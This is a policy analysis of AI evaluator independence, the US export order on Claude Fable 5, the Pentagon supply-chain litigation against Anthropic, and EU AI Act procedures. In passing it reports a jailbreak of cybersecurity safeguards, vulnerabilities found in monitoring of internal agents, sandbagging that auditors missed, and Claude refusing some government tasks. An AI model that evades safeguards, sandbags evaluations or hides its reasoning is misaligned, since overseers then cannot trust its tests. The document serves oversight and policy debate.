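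Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can examine a leading AI model in depth. Random assignment achieves less when one evaluator specialises in biological weapons and another in deception. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where starting with a new client is expensive. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down, but most AI evaluators do not report to a regulator with that kind of power.

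The lesson from Gujarat for AI is that rules against false reports may do little good while the company under audit can choose a more lenient auditor next time. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, and it would be wrong to assume that they mislead people as often as Gujarat's auditors, who produced cheap, routine reports that the regulator barely read.

### Accenture's two roles

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would supply embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The evaluators' tasks include trying to provoke bad behaviour in models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now but wants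 pooled or government funding in the long term. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Accenture may also work for other developers and that Anthropic may bring in other evaluators.

Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a business group built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture could therefore lose consulting work as well as the evaluation contract if it found that Claude was unsafe. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but also gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with both developers.

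There are good reasons to use a company like Accenture. It has far more staff than a small nonprofit and could more easily survive losing one client. Its consultants also know how businesses use AI, and Anthropic expects that knowledge to inform the evaluations. However, Duflo and colleagues considered whether large auditors with reputations to protect would report honestly without a regulator watching, and thought recent American history suggested they would not.

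On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture's consulting partnership is hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial business.

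The condition on payment is easier to meet but prevents less than it might seem to, because a developer can promise the same fee whatever the evaluator finds and then decline to renew the contract. The signatories also wanted evaluators protected from retaliation, which would help if the protection covered the loss of future work.

METR accepts no payment from developers. In September it was discussing embedded work at Anthropic, which it would fund itself. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment doesn't remove personal ties, but METR has no consulting business to lose if it publishes an unwelcome finding.

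### The dispute over editorial control

Developers can also influence a finding by controlling what an evaluator publishes. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

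One proposal for protecting trade secrets was to have company employees watch embedded evaluation teams at work, and another was to stop an evaluator from working inside two developers at the same time. Both would reduce leaks but could make evaluators less independent. Staff may say less in front of a colleague sent to watch, and an evaluator that can work inside only one developer at a time has more to lose by offending it.

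Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

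These replies only partly contradict what Reuters' sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators, which have the least reputation to bargain with. OpenAI's denial concerned the full text. Most of what an evaluator sees inside a company is confidential, so a broad right to redact can still remove much of the evidence for a finding. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

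Trade secrets can overlap with the evidence about risk, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. For example, details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to competitors and also be the best evidence of whether the model learned to hide its reasoning. The terms that both companies announced in the following weeks generally let the developer decide whether secrecy or disclosure matters more, though they allowed some evaluators to object to redactions or explain their effect.

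### Proposals for stronger audits

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose labelling audits with one of four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system, while those at the higher levels take less for granted and examine the whole organisation.

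Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of advanced AI. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Such a label would have been useful on METR's first review of Anthropic, because METR said its methods could not withstand a developer determined to game them.

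An assurance level does not show whether the auditor had a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues propose separate safeguards for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. A public register of conflicts of interest could list an evaluator's other contracts with a developer, its shareholdings and its staff's previous jobs. The register would make Accenture's position easy to see without changing the firm's incentives.

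Moving between jobs at developers and auditors can create another conflict of interest. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to be lenient, and one who used to work there may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, during which people cannot make such moves, to apply in both directions.

They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with standards subject to government approval. Their model is the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but that this proposal failed. An auditor of auditors would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's engineers if it repeated some of the auditors' work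 as well as checking their paperwork.

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A common standard gives a small evaluator a reason to refuse poor terms it might feel obliged to accept without one. It works only if most credible evaluators follow it, because otherwise the developer can hire one that does not.

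A pooled fund would deal more directly with payment. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, since philanthropic donations are unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. No single developer could then punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But if developers also ran the fund, they might together favour evaluators that suited the whole industry. Gujarat's reform avoided this problem because the researchers assigned the auditors and held the money.

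*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposals for contract terms. Embedded evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and would receive anything else they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would see each report before publication and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

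These terms would also require the developer to respond to the findings. A senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing them, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and later report on its progress. Serious disputes would go to the board or another oversight body, then to a government agency if the company's own procedures failed. The developer could contest a finding, but it would have to do so publicly instead of ignoring the report.

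### Audit laws and the White House Accord

American lawmakers have so far focused more on whether audits take place than on who chooses the auditor. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework that includes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The developer therefore hires its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The audit also covers only compliance, and a company might meet every requirement and still have a dangerous model. Outsiders can use the published framework to compare a developer's conduct with its promises, but to dispute the auditor's conclusion they would also need the evidence behind it.

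Two California bills would regulate auditors. Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries. A family like the Raines might then have to overcome a certificate they never had a chance to contest. It would therefore be especially important to prevent developers from choosing the most lenient body.

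AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits. The agency would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct from the public, but being able to report misconduct is different from having a right to get a mistaken audit corrected. The company would still choose which enrolled auditor to use.

The companies that signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. President Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but according to Reuters it does not explain how to conduct the reviews. Each company can therefore pick its auditor and negotiate what the auditor publishes. If it dislikes the result, it can choose a different auditor next time. Members of the public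 who distrust the result have no formal way to challenge it.

Gujarat's experience also suggests that a legal duty to have an audit does not ensure that every plant submits one. Around three in ten plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year, even though they risked closure and the loss of water and electricity, sometimes because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

### Cost, scarce expertise and leaks

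Honest audits are more expensive than careless ones. Gujarat's reformed fee was nearly double the usual price. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated total costs of $1,300 per plant, including the cost of reducing pollution, against benefits of $7,300. No comparable estimate exists for AI, and the benefits would depend heavily on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Developers also have to spend staff time explaining their systems and finding records. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing this burden with standard contracts and a dedicated company contact. Small evaluations can also be useful. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

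The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says the right mix of outside assessment depends partly on the developer's own expertise. That makes sense if the only purpose is to find faults, because a developer with excellent biologists may learn little from hiring more. But an in-house team, however expert, cannot give the public an independent opinion.

Scarce expertise is a more serious objection, because even an independent evaluator learns little from a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to learn much from evaluations about how a model would behave outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents. Strict independence rules would also exclude some of the people best able to improve the tests, because many have worked for developers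 or want to. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators pool their expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia. A sensible compromise would be to apply the strictest rules to whoever writes the conclusions and let people with conflicts of interest give technical advice if they disclose their ties.

Leaks are a real risk because embedded evaluators may come across secrets that have nothing to do with their work. Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations and limiting what they can take off the premises. They also suggest cooling-off periods, here to stop evaluators from carrying one developer's secrets to another. These measures protect secrets without giving the developer control over the evaluator's conclusions, so the risk of leaks does not justify giving the developer a general right to approve reports.

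## Two US government findings against Anthropic's models

Embedded evaluators can criticise a developer but cannot stop it from selling a model. The US government can, and it acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Both decisions took effect before Anthropic had seen the government's evidence. Anthropic challenged the March decision in two courts, which disagreed, while the June dispute ended without a public proceeding.

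### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched both off for all customers worldwide three days later. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar Anthropic from distributing the models to any foreign national. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. American export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

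The order left Anthropic free to serve Americans, but Anthropic cut off everyone, probably because a company that sells software over the internet seldom knows its customers' nationality. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of its kind. Most of what the public learned about the reasons came from Anthropic, which said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. News reports traced the discovery to Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. A US official confirmed that the order existed, but the government published no findings. Outsiders therefore never learned how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker, or why a weakness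 in Fable 5's safeguards called for restricting Mythos 5 too. It is also unclear how a ban on foreigners would have stopped an American criminal from using the same jailbreak.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company thought the order might have resulted from a "misunderstanding". Anthropic described the weakness as narrow and said that weaker models answered similar requests. It also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

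The comparison with weaker models is an argument about marginal risk. If a criminal could get the same help from a model already on sale, blocking Fable 5 would hardly protect anyone. But a stronger model may answer the same request with much more skill and find flaws that a weaker one overlooks. A fair test would give both models the same requests and have security experts compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Outsiders could not run that test because they did not have the requests.

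The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, without a public hearing. Officials may have overestimated how serious the jailbreak was, Anthropic may have fixed it, or the two sides may have made a deal. Nobody outside the discussions can tell whether the order was a false alarm or a sensible emergency measure.

### The case for acting first and explaining later

If the jailbreak helped people break into computer networks, giving Anthropic two weeks to respond would also have given attackers two more weeks to use it. Publishing the reasons might also have led attackers to the jailbreak. The harm from a false alarm was fairly limited in this case, since Anthropic lost less than three weeks of sales on two models and its customers could fall back on older ones. Missing a real danger could have been many times worse.

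These arguments justify deciding quickly and keeping some information from the public, but they don't justify withholding the evidence from the developer. Anthropic would have had to repair the safeguard, so it needed the details. With a written explanation, it could have reproduced the jailbreak and shown the government how other models responded to the same requests.

The need for haste also fades. Within a few days, officials should be able to write down what they found and why it matters. A reasonable rule would end an emergency order after about a week unless the government has given the developer its evidence and persuaded someone independent to extend the order.

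Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it wanted a statutory process for blocking unsafe models that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The supply chain dispute had already shown that a statutory process does not guarantee these qualities.

### How Anthropic became a supply chain risk

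The March dispute began with Anthropic's safety judgement about its own model. The facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's approval. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

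In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had concluded from its training and testing that Claude was not safe for either use. He said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

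When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that the model was insecure. But he said that if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that the military needs it.

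Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. An official finished a four-page risk memo after the announcement, on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March.

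### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive technology purchases. Both required him to determine in writing that exclusion was necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The laws differ in how they define the risk and protect the supplier.

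The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Secretary must consult other officials and explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered, but the law does not give the supplier a hearing first. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

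The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage the technology, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it decides. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the head of the agency may temporarily delay the notice, but must then give both "as soon as practicable".

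Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
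| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because arguing openly over a contract is not sabotage | Yes, because Claude might not perform as the military needed |
| Was it enough to hear Anthropic after the decision? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

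### What it means to manipulate a model

The Pentagon argued in its memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave the company an "operational veto" and therefore met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed, writing that Section 3252 targets hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. Amodei had stated the limits openly, whereas a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and broken them in secret.

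Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, the majority in the D.C. Circuit, were interpreting a broader definition. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes their reading from Anthropic's later petition. They took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and the Pentagon did not need to show malice. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. This training is a form of control, and it could prevent Claude from doing what a military user wants.

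The text gives each side some support. The word "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress did not require malice for the others. But lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and this list begins with sabotage. The majority's reading also covers nearly every AI supplier, since all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues that this reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The law also requires that an exclusion be necessary, but that requirement would limit it only if courts examine the claim of necessity closely.

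It also matters whether a restriction is in the contract or in the model. Lin found it undisputed that the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority emphasised that Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from performing government tasks more than once. Those incidents are a reason to worry about unexpected refusals, but they do not show that Claude would have enforced the two disputed limits.

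Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). A summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. This is presumably an error for "did not", because the majority relied on that conclusion to rule against the company.

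### Deference to the Secretary

Judges usually defer to the government on national security because officials know more about the threats and bear responsibility for mistakes. Lin accepted this but still expected a reason to think that Anthropic in particular might sabotage its model.

The risk memo, by Under Secretary Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change Claude, the company has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests and approves before use. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the only remaining concern specific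 to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which the Pentagon based largely on the company's public criticism.

Michael was also a poor choice of assessor. He was the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, but the regulations required an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. He was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. On 2 March he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo. Two days later he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin took this as further evidence that security was a pretext. Even if Michael believed both statements, he was hardly impartial about a company he was negotiating with.

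The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm analysis, explains that the government had also dropped its claim about deployed models in this case. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could, in theory, supply altered updates.

The two courts drew different conclusions from similar evidence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Lin considered these refusals a routine fault that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix, and found no sign of malice or even negligence. The other court's majority treated refusals of government tasks as evidence that Claude might fail when the military needed it.

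They also disagreed about a remark an Anthropic executive had made to a software supplier, questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The majority thought the episode had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

The majority's concern is reasonable, because a commander does not need proof of malice to avoid a tool that might refuse an order. But it is mainly a reason to buy from another company, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. The designation also stopped other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules could not adequately deal with subcontractors. She replied that the memo had not mentioned this problem, and that existing rules already restrict the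 use of excluded subcontractors.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth. The majority eventually held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

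### A chance to respond after the decision

Anthropic knew before 27 February that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it had not seen the case for calling it a security risk. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company received notice on 4 March and the determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued. Anthropic could then ask the Pentagon to reconsider. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the reaffirmation too.

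The D.C. Circuit majority held that this was enough, finding that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority also treated procedural shortfalls as harmless, because hearing the company first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

Lin applied the Mathews factors and came to the opposite conclusion about the designation before her. Anthropic stood to lose its reputation and its eligibility for government work. The risk of error was serious because the memo was wrong about how Claude works, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake. The government had shown no urgency that would justify denying Anthropic the chance to do so.

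Lin cited earlier decisions of the D.C. Circuit. On 18 August that court had ruled for Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that, unless the government has a specific need for haste, it must first show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Anthropic says the September ruling conflicts with the court's precedents on due process.

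The harmless-error argument is the weakest part of the majority's position. An official who has publicly announced a final decision is unlikely to change it after a hearing, so the argument leaves companies least protected from the officials least willing to listen. The June reaffirmation shows that hearing Anthropic did not change the Pentagon's decision, but by then the Pentagon had been defending the designation in court for almost three months, and a reversal would have been embarrassing.

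Urgency is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months. The risk of disrupting military operations was a good reason to withdraw gradually, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not have heard Anthropic's reply in the first week.

### Punishment for speech or a failed negotiation

The government may decline to do business with a company whose terms it dislikes, but the First Amendment generally forbids it to punish the company for criticising the government. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

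Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The government pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty until he refused the Pentagon's terms. Lin answered that the Pentagon had also tolerated the restrictions for two years, and had not called Anthropic a risk until the dispute became public.

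The government's best evidence is the ultimatum of 24 February, in which Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused his terms. Lin's account does not mention any demand that the company stay silent. The breadth of the punishment is the best evidence for Anthropic, because forbidding a military supplier to use Claude in its unrelated civilian business would not make any weapon safer. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that ban.

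Lin and the D.C. Circuit may have disagreed partly because Lin considered the ban together with Trump's order and the designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Anthropic's refusal may have led to the exclusion, and its public criticism may have made the rest of the punishment so severe.

### Where the designation stands

Lin's ruling did not restore Anthropic's military business. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) pointed out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that the ruling left the second designation in place. The D.C. Circuit then upheld that designation, so contractors that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon still face legal risk. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

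On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In California, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order of 26 March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final ruling, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported that observers expected the government to challenge that ruling too.

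Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before supplying its reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

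That warning also applies to candour about safety, because Anthropic had told a major customer that its model was not reliable enough for a particular use.

### Evidence from the lawsuits and from the models

The lawsuits made public much more than the government had volunteered. The date on Michael's memo showed that he had finished it after Hegseth announced the designation, and his emails showed that he had continued to negotiate. On 17 March he said in a sworn statement that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but in a second statement a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The Pentagon filed its entire record on the California court's public docket, so it could hardly claim that secrecy had prevented it from showing Anthropic the evidence earlier.

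Nothing comparable emerged about Fable 5. That order would also have been harder for Anthropic to challenge, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export control law from ordinary judicial review. The company could probably have brought constitutional claims, but the government lifted the order before any court had to consider them.

The Fable 5 finding at least started from a reported jailbreak, which experts could have repeated to measure how much help it gave. The supply chain finding was mainly a prediction about what Anthropic might do, and testing Claude cannot show whether the company will remain trustworthy.

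Tests could still have answered part of the question. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record explaining why those tests would miss a hidden change. It is sensible to worry that tests can miss such changes, since auditors in the experiments often missed the planted flaws, but that worry applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, whose models the Pentagon was willing to use.

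The claim that Claude might refuse military tasks would have been easier to check. The Pentagon could have given a representative set of lawful tasks to the government version of Claude and its competitors, and counted the refusals. A high count for Claude would have given the Pentagon a stronger case and Anthropic something specific to dispute or fix. Lin's account of the record mentions no such comparison.

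## The EU AI Act: a written procedure for contesting a finding

During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic said it wanted a statutory process for blocking unsafe models. The European Union has such a process in its AI Act of 2024. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a large AI model, order its developer to withdraw it and fine the developer. It also sets out how the developer can reply. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work, and its powers to enforce the rules on models took effect on 2 August 2026.

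The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the amended text. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules on testing models and imposing fines. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

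Under the Act, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and serve as the basis for many products. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are products such as chatbots or programs for screening job applicants.

### Disputing the classification

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model called Heron with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". This puts Heron in the class of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of Heron crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

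The company can use the notification to argue that Heron is an exception. It might say that most of the training went into translation and that Heron is poor at hacking and biology. It would then have to show that Heron's low scores reflect its actual abilities, which is hard, as the auditors in the UK sandbagging game discovered. The company bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

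Article 52(5) lets a company request a reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model, and again six months after each unsuccessful reassessment. The company must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission can still decline to reassess. This right covers only models that the Commission designated on its own initiative or after an expert warning. Heron's developer notified the Commission itself, so on a literal reading it has no right to request a reassessment after a refusal, but it could argue that a refusal has the same effect as a designation.

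Even where reassessment is available, it is a poor remedy for a company that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence, because the company has no new reasons to offer and would have to go to court.

### When outsiders have to test the model

The classification brings extra duties but does not mean that Heron is unsafe. Article 55 requires the company to evaluate Heron with state-of-the-art methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The article does not mention outside evaluators. The company and the Commission could also disagree about what counts as state of the art, because Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of such models.

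The company can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

The Code's safety chapter, as published in 2025, requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough but could not find any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

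The developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies, and it appoints the evaluators. The AI Office can check the developer's reasoning later. A developer that does not follow the Code must satisfy the Commission that it complies in another adequate way, so it could try to justify using no outside evaluators.

### From an expert warning to a test

The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. If the panel suspects that Heron poses a concrete risk in the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90, setting out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to. Article 90 does not give the company a right to see the alert or reply to it.

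Next, the Commission asks for the company's documents under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office can hold informal talks with the company, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

Article 92 lets the Commission test Heron if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers do, which would make it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare Heron for them. Anthropic agreed to give METR something like an employee's access, but Heron's developer could be fined for refusing the Commission.

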